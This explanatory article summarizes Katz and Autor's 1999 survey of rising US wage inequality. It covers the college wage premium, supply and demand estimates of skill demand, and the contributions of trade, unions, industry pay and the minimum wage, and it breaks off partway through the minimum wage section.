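# Katz and Autor's 1999 chapter "Changes in the Wage Structure and Earnings Inequality"

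## What the chapter is and the rise in wage inequality it set out to explain

Pay in the United States became much more unequal in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Gaps widened between high and low earners, between college graduates and people who had stopped at high school, and among workers of the same sex, age and schooling. *Changes in the Wage Structure and Earnings Inequality* (1999), by Lawrence Katz and David Autor, two economists then at Harvard University, surveys the research on this rise in inequality. It fills pages 1463 to 1555 of volume 3A of the *Handbook of Labor Economics*. A preliminary draft (Katz and Autor, 1998) had circulated the year before. By April 2026 the bibliographic index EconPapers listed 1,322 citations to the chapter.

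The "wage structure" of the title is the pattern of pay differences between and within groups of workers. Economists had offered four main explanations for why these differences grew: new technology that favored skilled workers, competition from abroad, slower growth in the supply of educated workers, and the weakening of unions and the minimum wage. These explanations are compatible, so the task was to find out how much each contributed. Katz and Autor concentrated on the United States, using its data to show what different methods can and cannot establish, and compared it with other rich countries.

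Katz and Autor take their central idea from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who in the 1970s described the wage structure as the outcome of a "race between technological development and access to education". Tinbergen conjectured that technology keeps raising employers' demand for educated workers, while schools and universities keep raising the supply. The pay advantage of the educated shrinks when supply grows faster than demand and widens when demand grows faster. Graduates can therefore become a larger share of workers while their pay rises relative to everyone else's.

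### How to measure a pay gap

Economists usually express pay gaps in natural logarithms, so that a given percentage difference counts the same at every level of pay. A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm. A raise from $10.00 to $10.50 an hour is 4.9 log points, or 5 percent. The two measures differ more for larger changes, and an increase of 34 log points is about 40 percent.

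The 90-10 differential is the log difference between the wage of a worker who earns more than 90 percent of workers and the wage of one who earns more than only 10 percent. If the first earns $1,600 a week and the second $400, the ratio is 4 and the differential is 139 log points. The measure spans ordinary wages but excludes the extremes at either end, where survey answers are least reliable.

The college wage premium is the gap in average pay between college and high school graduates. If college graduates average $900 a week and high school graduates average $600, the premium is 41 log points, or 50 percent.

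Residual inequality, also called within-group inequality, is wage inequality among workers with the same measured characteristics, such as schooling and experience. For example, two 40-year-old men who both left school after twelfth grade might earn $800 and $500 a week. Schooling and experience cannot explain this gap of 47 log points, but unmeasured ability, luck, or one man's job at a better-paying firm might.

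### American wages from 1963 to 1995

The main data come from the March supplement to the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. Each March, respondents report their earnings for the previous calendar year. Katz and Autor used the weekly earnings of full-time, full-year workers, meaning those who worked at least 35 hours a week for at least 40 weeks. They excluded anyone who reported earning less than half the 1982 minimum wage in real terms. Including these very low reports makes inequality appear to fall implausibly fast in the 1960s.

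Over the 32 years, wages at the 90th percentile rose about 34 log points more than wages at the 10th, among both men and women. Men in the bottom quarter of the male wage distribution had essentially no real wage gain over the period. Most of the widening came after 1979. From 1979 to 1995, the 90-10 differential rose by 27 log points for men and 31 for women.

For men and women together, it rose by only 19, because women were also catching up with men. Over the full period the median woman gained 23 log points on the median man, almost all of it after 1979. Women were overrepresented among the low-paid, so their gains raised the lower part of the combined distribution and partly offset the growing gaps within each sex.

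The college wage premium rose in the 1960s, fell substantially in the 1970s and then rose sharply. Between 1979 and 1987, college graduates' wages rose by 12 log points relative to those of high school graduates. The premium continued to rise in the early 1990s, but more slowly. Any explanation has to account for the fall as well as the rises, which a force that grows stronger every year cannot do by itself.

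Residual inequality was fairly stable in the 1960s, began to grow among men in the 1970s while the college premium was falling, and grew quickly for both sexes in the 1980s. Katz and Autor concluded from this difference in timing that the trends in residual inequality and the college premium were partly distinct, and that a single rise in "the return to skill" would not fully explain both.

To weigh one against the other they split the variance of log wages, a standard measure of spread. For each year and sex they ran a regression that predicts a worker's log wage from education, experience, region and race. Least-squares regression leaves residuals uncorrelated with its predictions, so the variance divides exactly:

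variance of log wages = variance of predicted wages + variance of residuals

The predicted part measures inequality between groups, and the residual part measures inequality within them. From 1963 to 1995, the residual part accounted for about 60 percent of the growth in variance for each sex. It contributed more because it was larger to begin with, even though between-group inequality grew somewhat faster in proportion. Among men in 1963, the measured characteristics explained only 32 percent of the variance. The shares also depend on the dates chosen. From 1979 to 1995, when the college premium was rising, the between-group part accounted for 47 percent of the growth among men.

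The residual figure is less certain than the others. Katz and Autor repeated their measurements in other samples of the Current Population Survey and in the decennial census, and found that the sources agreed well on trends in the college premium but not on trends in residual inequality. In the survey samples, residual inequality accounted for roughly two thirds of the growth in overall inequality during the 1980s, whereas in the census the variance of the residuals barely changed between 1979 and 1989. Every source showed residual inequality growing from the 1970s on, but Katz and Autor called its size and exact timing "elusive", and economists later argued over how much of the growth was real. Goldin and Katz (2007), in *Long-run changes in the US wage structure*, attributed most of the increase in wage inequality since 1980 to educational differentials.

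The survey also presents evidence against two reasons that rising wage inequality might exaggerate the change in how well people live: that low-wage workers received better benefits in exchange, and that workers merely began to trade places more often from year to year. Brooks Pierce of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, using employers' records of what they spent on benefits, found a 90-10 differential of 175 log points for total hourly compensation in 1994, against 157 for wages alone. The gap in compensation had also risen somewhat more than the gap in wages since 1986. Peter Gottschalk and Robert Moffitt followed individual men through the 1970s and 1980s and separated each man's average earnings over nine years from his yearly ups and downs. The variance of both grew by about 40 percent, which means that men's earnings became less steady and the long-run differences between them widened.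 Those long-run differences accounted for roughly two thirds of the total increase in variance.

### The longer record and other countries

Comparable data on individual wages and schooling begin with the 1940 census. The wage structure narrowed dramatically in the 1940s, which the economic historians Claudia Goldin and Robert Margo named the Great Compression. Inequality among men then grew in every later decade, fastest in the 1980s, and by 1990 had fully reversed the compression. White-collar workers had also lost much of their wage advantage over blue-collar workers around the First World War, and by 1990 they had not regained it. The college premium, by contrast, had returned to its 1915 level by 2005, according to Goldin and Katz (2007) in *The race between education and technology*.

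Between 1950 and 1990, educated workers became far more plentiful, yet their relative pay rose. This is Katz and Autor's main reason for thinking that demand for these workers had been growing for decades, well before the personal computer. But unions expanded and wartime controls limited wages in the 1940s, and unions declined in the 1980s, so the historical record is also consistent with an institutional explanation.

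Skill differentials narrowed in the 1970s in all twelve countries that Katz and Autor compared. Katz, Loveman and Blanchflower (1995), in *A Comparison of Changes in the Structure of Wages*, linked that narrowing to the entry of baby boomers, many of them graduates, into the labor market. In the 1980s, inequality rose steeply in the United States and Britain and modestly in Canada, Australia, Japan and Sweden, but it kept falling in France and Italy until the middle of the decade. Italy's large increase came in the 1990s, after the country abolished the *scala mobile*, a cost-of-living adjustment that had favored the low-paid.

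These countries had access to much the same technology and traded in the same world markets. From this, Freeman and Katz (1994), in *Rising Wage Inequality*, inferred that supply and demand had acted similarly everywhere and could not explain most of the international differences, whereas wage-setting institutions clearly correlated with them. Five years later, Katz and Autor agreed that institutions mattered, but pointed out that growth in the supply of skilled workers had also slowed most in the United States and Britain.

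### Supply, demand and institutions

The framework that Katz and Autor built to handle both kinds of cause treats each person's wage as a competitive wage multiplied by a relative rent. The competitive wage is what supply and demand would produce. The rent is whatever lifts actual pay above that level or holds it below. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, and averaging over everyone in group *k* gives

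Yₖ = Yₖᶜ + Rₖ

where Yₖ is the group's average log wage, Yₖᶜ its average competitive log wage and Rₖ its average log rent. They concentrated on three sources of rent that researchers can try to measure: working in a high-paying industry, belonging to a union, and earning a wage that the legal minimum has raised. "Rent" is a loose label here, since extra pay for an unpleasant or dangerous job ends up in the same term.

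A group's relative pay can change even when the market value of its work does not. Suppose 30 percent of a group belongs to unions and membership raises pay by 20 log points. Unions then add 6 log points to the group's average pay. If membership drops to 20 percent, the average falls by 2 log points, with no change in technology, trade or schooling. It would also fall if the union premium shrank while membership stayed the same.

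The framework also implies that, in comparisons between countries, stable wages don't prove that demand for unskilled workers has been stable. Where unions or governments hold wages in place, a fall in demand may raise unemployment instead of lowering pay.

It is hard to tell a market change from a change in rents. Katz and Autor illustrated the problem with a diagram of an economy that has only skilled and unskilled workers. It plots the relative wage of skilled workers against their relative employment, and the economy moves from point A to point B, where both are higher. Both rose for American college graduates in the 1980s. In a made-up example, skilled workers earn 40 log points more than unskilled workers at A and 50 more at B, and the growth in their numbers would by itself cut the gap by 10.

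On the market account, employers were on their demand curve throughout, so the extra supply should have lowered the gap from 40 to 30 log points. The gap instead rose to 50, so demand must have shifted outward by enough to add 20 log points.

The institutional account can explain the same change without a shift in demand. Suppose the competitive gap was initially 60 log points, which is point C on the diagram, but unions had won unskilled workers a rent of 20, so the observed gap was 40. The supply of skilled workers then grew, and the competitive gap fell to 50. If the rent had remained, the observed gap would have been 30, at point D. Instead the rent disappeared and the observed gap rose to 50, so the economy again moved from A to B. The 20 log points that looked like a demand shift are now the lost rent. A mixture of a demand shift and a lost rent would fit equally well.

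The accounts differ over how firms decide how many unskilled workers to hire. The pure institutional account requires employers who pay unskilled workers above-market wages to hire as many of them as they would at the competitive wage. That could happen if unions and employers bargained over jobs as well as pay. If firms instead base hiring on the wages they actually pay, the observed combinations of wages and employment lie on demand curves, and the supply-and-demand calculation correctly measures the demand shift even when rents are present. The loss of rents then affects how many unskilled workers have jobs. Katz and Autor doubted that firms ignore actual wages when hiring. Evidence from union contracts suggested that they do not, and the assumption is even less plausible for the minimum wage, where nobody bargains over the number of jobs.

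Researchers have dealt with the problem in two ways. Some begin with supply and demand, see how much of the observed change in wages and employment a purely competitive model can explain, and treat the rest as possible evidence of institutional change. Katz and Kevin Murphy used this approach in 1992. It requires relatively few measurements, but it can lead researchers to attribute the effects of union decline to technology or trade, especially if firms were off their demand curves.

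Others remove the institutional effects first. John Bound and George Johnson, also in 1992, estimated how much changes in industry and union pay premiums had affected each group's wages, subtracted those amounts, and applied a supply-and-demand model to the remainder. The result is only as accurate as those estimates. A high-paying industry may simply employ more skilled people, in which case part of its premium is a return to skill. The current pay gap between union and nonunion workers does not show what everyone would earn if unions were twice as large. And if market pressure weakened the unions or kept legislators from raising the minimum wage, subtracting the institutional effect also removes part of the market's effect. Katz and Autor therefore thought the most promising evidence would come from institutional changes that were arguably independent of the market, such as changes in the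 federal minimum wage, which binds tightly in low-wage states and hardly at all in high-wage ones.

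## How the chapter measures changes in the demand for educated workers

In their own estimates, Katz and Autor start from supply and demand without first removing the effects of institutions. They can't observe demand directly, so they infer it from changes in each group's pay and employment. This assumes that employers are on their demand curves, meaning that they choose how many workers to hire based on the wages they actually pay.

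### Could supply alone explain the changes?

If demand stays the same, a group of workers that becomes more plentiful should see its relative pay fall. Individual groups can depart from this pattern, because an influx of young graduates may also lower the pay of older ones, but the pattern must hold on balance. The test is to multiply each group's change in relative wages by the change in its share of all labor and add up the products. The sum cannot be positive if demand is stable, so a positive sum means that demand shifted. A negative sum means only that changes in supply could explain the wage changes without a shift in demand.

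Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, applied this test to 64 groups, defined by sex, four levels of schooling and eight levels of work experience. They averaged their data over five-year periods and compared each pair of periods. The six comparisons among the periods centered on 1965, 1970, 1975 and 1980 gave five negative sums and one close to zero. All four comparisons with the period centered on 1985 gave positive sums. Over the full 25 years, college graduates' share of hours worked doubled from 13.0 to 26.3 percent, yet their relative pay still rose.

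Katz and Murphy then removed a straight-line trend from each group's wages and quantities and repeated the test. Eight of the ten sums were now negative, so steady growth in demand, combined with uneven growth in supply, could account for most of the changes in relative wages. The sum for 1980 to 1985 remained positive, which suggested that growth in demand for women and educated workers had sped up in the 1980s.

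### An equation for the college wage premium

The test can detect a shift in demand but cannot measure its size. For that, Katz and Autor divide all workers into two groups. College equivalents are college graduates plus half of those with some college. High school equivalents are the other half, plus everyone with twelve or fewer years of schooling. The two groups together produce the economy's output, Q:

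Q = [α(aNc)^ρ + (1 − α)(bNh)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Nc and Nh are the quantities of college-equivalent and high-school-equivalent labor, and a and b are their productivities. The share α reflects how much of the economy's work goes to college equivalents. The parameter ρ determines how easily one group can replace the other. Economists usually express this ease of replacement as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage change in the relative use of the two groups that goes with a 1 percent change in their relative wage. The formula assumes that σ is the same at all times and for any mix of workers.

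If each group earns its marginal product, meaning what one more hour of its work adds to output, then dividing one marginal product by the other gives the relative wage:

wc/wh = [α/(1 − α)] × (a/b)^ρ × (Nc/Nh)^(ρ − 1)

Since ρ − 1 equals −1/σ, taking logarithms and collecting the technology terms into a single quantity, D, gives

log(wc/wh) = (1/σ)[D − log(Nc/Nh)]

where D = σ log[α/(1 − α)] + (σ − 1) log(a/b).

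In Tinbergen's race between demand and supply, the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how much the wage premium changes when relative demand, D, and relative supply grow at different rates. If demand grows by 10 log points more than supply, the premium rises by about 7 log points when σ is 1.4 and by 2.5 when σ is 4.

Technology can raise D in two ways. It can shift work from high school to college workers, which raises α, or it can make college workers more productive in the jobs they already do, which raises a/b. A rise in a/b increases D only if σ is greater than 1. If σ is less than 1, the two groups are poor substitutes, and employers need fewer graduates when each one is more productive.

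In practice, D also includes everything else that changes the premium at a given relative supply. Cheaper computers, new opportunities to outsource routine work abroad and a shift in consumer spending from clothing to medical care would all raise D. The elasticity also combines different responses. If graduates become more expensive, firms may replace them, and customers may buy less of what graduates produce. A rise in D is therefore consistent with skill-biased technical change but does not measure it, and Katz and Autor turned to evidence from within industries to separate technology from other causes.

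### Estimating the effect of supply

The equation has two unknowns, σ and the path of D. Katz and Murphy dealt with this by assuming that D grew along a straight line, so that fluctuations in supply around its own trend would reveal σ. Fitting the equation to annual data for 1963 to 1987, they obtained

log(wc/wh) = −0.709 log(Nc/Nh) + 0.033 × time + constant

with time in years. The implied σ is 1/0.709, or 1.41. Multiplying the trend of 0.033 by 1.41 gives growth in demand of about 4.6 log points a year, compared with 3.9 for relative supply.

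The estimate also helps explain why the premium changed direction. It fell by 1.3 log points a year from 1971 to 1979 and rose by 1.6 a year from 1979 to 1987, a difference of 2.9. Growth in relative supply slowed between the two periods by about 1.9 log points a year, as the last baby boomers entered the labor market. Multiplied by 0.709, that slowdown accounts for 1.36 of the 2.9 log points, or almost half. Katz and Autor attributed the remaining 1.54 to faster growth in demand, although a loss of rents among less-educated workers would leave the same residual.

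Katz and Murphy were "somewhat skeptical" of their own estimate of the elasticity σ because it came from 25 observations that were not independent. Even if they had been independent, the standard error of 0.150 on the supply coefficient would allow values of σ from about 1 to 2.4. The fitted line also tracks the premium poorly from the late 1970s to the early 1980s.

Katz and Autor also found some support in studies of Canada, Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and South Korea, where a 10 percent increase in the relative supply of educated workers lowered their relative pay by 3 to 7 percent. Canada, which trades heavily with the United States, kept expanding its supply of graduates rapidly in the 1980s and had a much smaller rise in skill differentials than the United States did. This is some evidence against an objection from trade theory, based on a standard model of open economies, that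 a country's own supply of graduates affects wages only by changing the world's supply.

### Choosing an elasticity and solving for demand

Katz and Autor's second method does not require demand to follow a straight line. They choose a plausible value of σ and rearrange the equation to find D:

D = log(wcNc/whNh) + (σ − 1) log(wc/wh)

The first term is the relative wage bill, which is the total pay of college equivalents divided by the total pay of high school equivalents. If σ is 1, growth in the relative wage bill equals growth in demand. If σ is greater than 1, a rising premium increases the estimate of demand growth and a falling premium reduces it.

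The table gives Katz and Autor's figures for two decades, in log points a year. Growth in relative supply is growth in the relative wage bill minus growth in the relative wage.

| | 1970s | 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Relative wage bill | 4.25 | 4.05 |
| Relative wage | −0.74 | 1.51 |
| Relative supply | 4.99 | 2.54 |
| Demand if σ = 1 | 4.25 | 4.05 |
| Demand if σ = 1.4 | 3.95 | 4.65 |
| Demand if σ = 2 | 3.50 | 5.56 |

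If σ is 1.4, for example, demand in the 1980s grew by 4.05 + 0.4 × 1.51, or 4.65 log points a year. Whether demand grew faster in the 1980s than in the 1970s depends on the elasticity. Growth slowed slightly if σ is 1, sped up moderately if σ is 1.4 and sped up a great deal if σ is 2. Demand grew at the same rate in both decades if σ is about 1.09, so nearly all the values that Katz and Autor considered reasonable imply some acceleration.

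The importance of supply also depends on σ. The premium's annual growth was 2.25 log points higher in the 1980s than in the 1970s, and annual supply growth was 2.45 log points lower. Dividing 2.45 by σ gives the contribution of supply, which is 1.75 log points at σ = 1.4 and about 1.2 at σ = 2. At σ = 1.4, supply explains more than three quarters of the increase in the premium's growth. This is a larger share than in Katz and Murphy's data, where the premium's growth changed more and supply growth slowed less.

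With σ = 1.4, growth in demand drops to 2.97 log points a year for 1990 to 1996. Katz and Autor found this surprising because computers were still spreading and American trade with poorer countries was growing faster than in the 1980s. If either had caused the earlier acceleration, demand should have kept growing quickly.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

Katz and Murphy take the supply of graduates as given in their regression. This is reasonable insofar as people choose their schooling years before they work, and the size of each generation is set even earlier. But pay also affects who works, and employment rates fell among the groups whose relative wages declined after the 1970s. If weak demand drives less-educated people out of work, the measured relative supply of graduates rises along with D, and the regression understates how much supply lowers the premium. James Heckman, Lance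 Lochner and Christopher Taber checked for this by using the size of each generation to predict employment. Their estimates of σ stayed close to the 1.44 they had found without the correction.

The basic model also assumes full employment, which Katz and Autor thought plausible for the United States but clearly problematic for Europe. Their second method avoids both assumptions once σ is known, because it uses only the wages employers paid and the labor they hired. It still requires employers to be on their demand curves, and an outside estimate of σ may depend on the assumptions the method avoids.

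Sorting workers into two groups means treating everyone in a group as interchangeable, except that some workers' hours count for more than others'. Using more groups would be more realistic but much harder. With 64 groups, describing how each group's wage affects demand for every group takes 4,096 numbers. Bound and Johnson used 32 groups and assumed the same elasticity of substitution between every pair. This implies that a young male high school dropout can replace an experienced woman with a college degree as easily as he can replace a young male high school graduate.

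Age complicates the measurement because the college premium changed much more for younger workers than for older ones. Katz and Murphy found that, among workers with one to five years of experience, college graduates earned 1.61 times as much as high school graduates in 1969, 1.44 times as much in 1979 and 1.82 times as much in 1987. David Card and Thomas Lemieux showed in 2001 that the rise in the premium from 1975 to 1995 was largely confined to younger workers. They concluded that younger and older graduates are imperfect substitutes, and that each age group's premium therefore depends partly on its own supply of graduates.

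Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2021), in *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*, proposed a different explanation. The usual method assumes that a male graduate in his early thirties was as skilled in 2000 as his counterpart was in the 1960s. If the skills of graduates and nongraduates changed between generations, part of the apparent change in the price of skill is a change in its amount. To separate the two, they followed the wages of older workers, who have mostly stopped investing in new skills, so changes in their pay mainly reflect changes in price. This let them explain the different premiums of young and old without treating them as separate kinds of labor. They also found a higher σ and a smaller role for technology, because much of the rise in the premium came from graduates becoming more skilled relative to other workers. Katz and Autor had considered a version of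 this problem, citing a study in which adjusting for the changing quality of graduates made little difference to the estimated demand shifts. That study adjusted for the share of each generation that went to college, which is a less direct measure of skill than the wages of its older members.

Finally, the model holds σ, the elasticity of substitution between more and less educated workers, constant. Katz and Autor saw little reason to expect it to stay the same as technology changed, and they expected greater openness to trade to raise it by letting employers replace domestic workers with foreign ones. They had little direct evidence either way.

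### How large is the elasticity?

Katz and Autor concluded that σ was close to 1.4, with "a substantial range of uncertainty". An earlier review of cross-sectional studies had found values from 0.5 to 2.5. More recent estimates from American data clustered between 1.3 and 1.7, but much of this work used similar data and methods, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

Two biases may distort the published estimates. Researchers usually estimate 1/σ, the effect of supply on relative wages. If they or their editors discard estimates that are close to zero or have the wrong sign, the published average of 1/σ is too high and σ appears too small. Errors in measuring supply pull the estimated effect toward zero, which makes σ appear too large. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2024), in *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, found evidence of both biases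 but concluded that selective publication mattered more. Their corrected mean for σ is 4, with a lower bound of 2.

An earlier version of their study, *The Elasticity of Substitution between Skilled and Unskilled Labor*, reached the opposite conclusion. Its 729 estimates from 76 studies had a mean elasticity of 1.9, but its corrected value for the United States was only 0.6 to 0.9. The reversal shows that the result depends heavily on the correction method, which is a reason for caution about the new figure too.

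Katz and Autor's explanation depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between college and high school workers. If σ is 4, their formula implies that demand growth rose from about 2.0 log points a year in the 1970s to 8.6 in the 1980s, and slower supply growth explains only about a quarter of the turnaround in the college wage premium. If σ is 0.75, demand grew more slowly in the 1980s than in the 1970s, and slower supply growth more than explains the turnaround.

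### The premium since 1990

The two-group equation became the standard tool for studying the college premium. Economists often call it the canonical model, the name that Daron Acemoglu and David Autor gave it in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2010). As Bowlus and colleagues recount, estimates based on data from 1963 to 1987 predict the premium poorly after 1987. When researchers fit the equation to later periods and keep the straight-line trend, they typically get a σ with the wrong sign, which would mean that a larger supply of graduates raises their relative pay. Letting the trend's slope change in the early 1990s gives a plausible elasticity, but it implies that growth in the relative demand for graduates slowed just as computers were spreading.

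In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) fitted the model to data from 1914 to 2017, allowing the trend in demand to change after 1959 and again after 1992. They estimated σ at 1.62, and the model followed the premium closely over most of the century. It did less well in the 1940s, the late 1970s and the early 1980s. They thought that unions, minimum wages and government policy had probably affected the premium in those years.

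The next table shows Katz and Autor's results for the later periods, in log points per year. The columns for σ = 1 and σ = 4 come from applying the same formula to their wage and supply figures.

| | Relative wage | Relative supply | Demand, σ = 1 | Demand, σ = 1.62 | Demand, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1979 | 0.07 | 3.51 | 3.58 | 3.63 | 3.79 |
| 1979–1999 | 1.19 | 2.28 | 3.47 | 4.21 | 7.04 |
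| 1999–2017 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.28 | 2.76 |

The choice of elasticity greatly affects estimated demand growth for 1979 to 1999, when the premium was rising quickly, but has very little effect for 1999 to 2017, when the premium barely rose. Demand growth slowed after 1999 at every elasticity shown. Autor and colleagues, who dated the slowdown from the early 1990s, called it "puzzling" because they had expected computers, robots and artificial intelligence to make demand grow faster. They acknowledged that a model with only two kinds of worker may not capture the effects of these technologies well.

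Bowlus and colleagues argued that the 1990s slowdown in demand growth results from assuming that demand follows a smooth trend. That assumption produced a slowdown even with their new measures of skill. They then tried two alternatives: letting demand jump or change pace during recessions, and tying it to investment in information technology as a share of national income. Neither showed a slowdown in the 1990s. The recession-based version instead showed one that came after the 2001 recession and ended within a decade. This timing would fit the history of computing better, but a model whose trend can change at every recession can also match the data more easily, whatever actually drove demand.

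The premium has also become less important to overall inequality. Autor and colleagues calculated how unequal hourly wages would have been in one year with another year's returns to schooling. Higher returns to schooling accounted for 75 percent of the growth in the variance of log wages from 1980 to 2000, but 38 percent from 2000 to 2017. Most of the growth in the later period occurred within education groups, especially among college graduates.

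By 2017 the college wage premium had nevertheless risen to 67 log points, from 40 in 1979, which means that college graduates, including those with advanced degrees, earned about 96 percent more than high school graduates. At Autor and colleagues' elasticity, demand for college equivalents grew by 2.3 log points a year from 1999 to 2017, while their relative supply grew by 2.0. If supply had grown only 0.3 log points a year faster, the premium would have stayed at its 1999 level.

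## How much trade, unions and minimum wages explain

Katz and Autor's estimates of demand growth combine the effects of technology and trade, and possibly of lost rents (above-market pay). To separate these causes, they turned to studies of each. Every study needs an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, such as what American factories would have made without imports, or what nonmembers would earn if unions were stronger.

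### Trade with poorer countries

American imports of manufactured goods from less-developed countries grew from 0.8 percent of gross national product in 1970 to 2.3 percent in 1980 and 4.1 percent in 1996. Industries that compete with these imports employ many less-educated workers, while industries that export to the same countries employ more graduates.

Factor content analysis expresses this trade as an equivalent change in labor supply. Researchers estimate how many workers of each kind it takes to produce a country's exports, and how many it would have taken to make its imports at home. Suppose a country's imports would have required 90,000 high school workers and 10,000 college graduates, and its exports employ 50,000 of each. Trade then affects the labor market as if 40,000 high school workers had arrived and 40,000 college graduates had left. Dividing the resulting percentage change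 in relative supply by σ, the elasticity of substitution, gives the effect on the college wage premium.

George Borjas, Richard Freeman and Katz applied this method to the growth of trade with less-developed countries from 1980 to 1995. They found that this growth was equivalent to a 1.4 log point rise in the supply of high school equivalents relative to college equivalents. With σ at 1.4, that raised the college premium by 1 log point, out of a total increase of 19. Trade's contribution is also small at other values of σ, at just under 2 log points if σ is 0.75 and about a third of a point if it is 4. The effect on high school dropouts was larger, but immigration had increased the effective supply of the least-skilled workers much more than trade had.

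The hardest step is estimating who would have made the imported goods. Borjas and his coauthors assumed that American manufacturers would have used the mix of workers their industries employed in 1980. The economist Adrian Wood objected that imports from poor countries compete with the least skill-intensive producers in each industry, so an industry average understates the number of less-educated workers displaced. Using the 1980 mix partly addresses this objection because it predates most of the closures that later imports might have caused. The method can also overstate that number, because some imports have no close American substitute, and without them consumers might have bought goods or services that more-educated workers produce.

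The method also requires the change in trade to originate abroad. If the United States exported more goods made by graduates because it had trained more graduates, the trade would be a result of domestic supply, not a separate cause of changes in wages. The method also counts only goods that cross the border, although an employer who threatens to move production overseas may get workers to accept a wage cut without importing anything. Borjas and Valerie Ramey studied a related effect, the shrinking pay advantage of workers in durable goods industries exposed to trade, and found that it contributed only modestly to the growth in educational pay gaps.

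Other evidence suggests that trade may have played a larger role. States and cities that lost more manufacturing jobs had larger increases in wage inequality, at least in the short run. Much of the national increase also came between 1979 and 1985, when manufacturing employment fell sharply amid a deep recession and a strong dollar. These patterns do not separate the effect of trade from the effects of recessions and automation, which also eliminate manufacturing jobs.

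In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labor markets by how heavily their industries competed with Chinese imports. In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025), they date the start of the shock to the early 2000s. The United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, both after the period Borjas, Freeman and Katz had studied.

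*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed both places and individual workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, employment in the exposed places more than recovered, but the share of residents with jobs stayed low and manufacturing continued to shrink. Young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs in those places filled almost all the new positions. Few former manufacturing workers moved into other industries. Autor and colleagues found that the existing workers never fully regained their lost earnings, though most stayed in the labor market. They also found that fewer people moved into or out of the affected areas.

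These results are compatible with a small effect on the national premium. Comparing more and less exposed places shows how much worse the more exposed ones did, but it misses any effect that trade had on pay everywhere. Severe losses for a small group can also have little effect on a national average. If 3 percent of high school workers each lost 20 log points of pay, the average for all high school workers would fall by only 0.6 log points. The local studies do challenge the assumption, implicit in factor content analysis, that displaced workers enter a single national labor market where the pressure on wages is spread across everyone. A calculation that ends in 1995 also can't show how much trade mattered once China had become the world's leading exporter of manufactured goods.

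### Unions

Bound and Johnson assumed that membership raised pay by 15 percent in every group, in line with most estimates for the 1970s. From 1979 to 1988, union membership fell by 11.5 percentage points among male high school graduates and by 2.8 points among male college graduates. The effect on the pay gap between them was

0.15 × (11.5 − 2.8) = 1.3 log points

The college premium for men rose by 16.3 log points over the same years, so the decline in union membership accounts for 8 percent of the increase. Richard Freeman, who allowed the union premium to differ between groups and change over time, found an effect of 1.5 log points for all men and 4 log points for those aged 25 to 34.

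Both calculations leave out unions' effect on nonmembers' pay. If nonunion firms pay more to keep unions out, weaker unions also lower pay at those firms, and the calculated effect is too small. But high union wages may instead push workers into nonunion jobs and lower pay there. In that case, union decline raises nonmembers' pay, and the calculated effect is too large.

Unions matter more for overall inequality among men than for the college premium, because they narrow pay differences among their own members. They also narrow the gap between blue-collar and white-collar pay, but create one between members and similar nonmembers. Taking all three effects into account, Freeman attributed about 20 percent of the rise in the variance of men's log earnings from 1978 to 1988 to falling membership. David Card adjusted for differences between union and nonunion workers and put the share at about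 12 percent for 1973–74 to 1993.

John DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux reweighted the 1988 wage data to restore union members' larger 1979 share. In this simulation, they estimated that union decline explained 2.1 of the 19.5 log points (11 percent) by which the 90-10 differential had grown among men. The effect was strongest in the upper half of the distribution, where it explained a third of the widening of the gap between the 90th percentile and the median. For women, both they and Card found almost no effect.

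Later work supports the view that unions reduce inequality. For *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), Farber, Herbst and colleagues assembled surveys of about 980,000 people, mostly Gallup polls, going back to 1936. Data on individual union membership before 1973 had been scarce. They found that the income advantage of union households stayed between 10 and 20 log points despite large changes in who belonged. To separate the effect of unions from that of market conditions, they used the legalization of unions in 1935 and the decisions of the War Labor Board during the Second World War. They concluded that unions explain a significant share of the fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. This finding strengthens the institutional account of the Great Compression, but the effect of losing unions in the 1980s need not have been the reverse of the effect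 of gaining them.

### High-paying industries

Less-educated workers' relative pay also fell because fewer of them worked in high-paying industries. Their share of jobs in durable goods manufacturing fell sharply in the 1980s, while college graduates' share barely changed. Kevin Murphy and Finis Welch divided the economy into 49 industries and found that the college premium rose by 16.2 percent overall and by 12.0 percent within industries. Movement between industries could explain up to a quarter of the increase.

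That figure is a maximum, because part of the industries' pay advantage may be a return to skill. If so, the advantage should have grown in the 1980s as skill became more valuable. Alan Krueger found that the standard deviation of men's industry pay differences, adjusted for education and experience, rose from 0.147 in 1979 to 0.173 in 1983 but fell back to 0.149 by 1993. This is some evidence that the differences were mostly rents.

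With σ at 1.4, Katz and Autor's equation attributes about 5 log points of the premium's 15-point rise in the 1980s to faster growth in demand. Lost rents equal to a quarter of the rise would account for almost 4 log points, and Bound and Johnson's figure for unions adds 1.3. If employers' hiring did not respond to the loss of these rents, slower growth in supply and the lost rents could together explain the rise without any acceleration in demand, a possibility that Katz and Autor acknowledged. But the two figures overlap, since many of the lost factory jobs were union jobs. Industry shifts also explain less of the contrast with the 1970s. Among young workers, the premium's growth differed between the two decades by 33.8 percentage points, and 29.2 of those points arose within industries.

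### The minimum wage

Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices and other wages rose. The minimum fell by almost 40 log points relative to the median wage between 1979 and 1989. In 1979 many workers, especially women, earned almost exactly the minimum, but far fewer did by the late 1980s.

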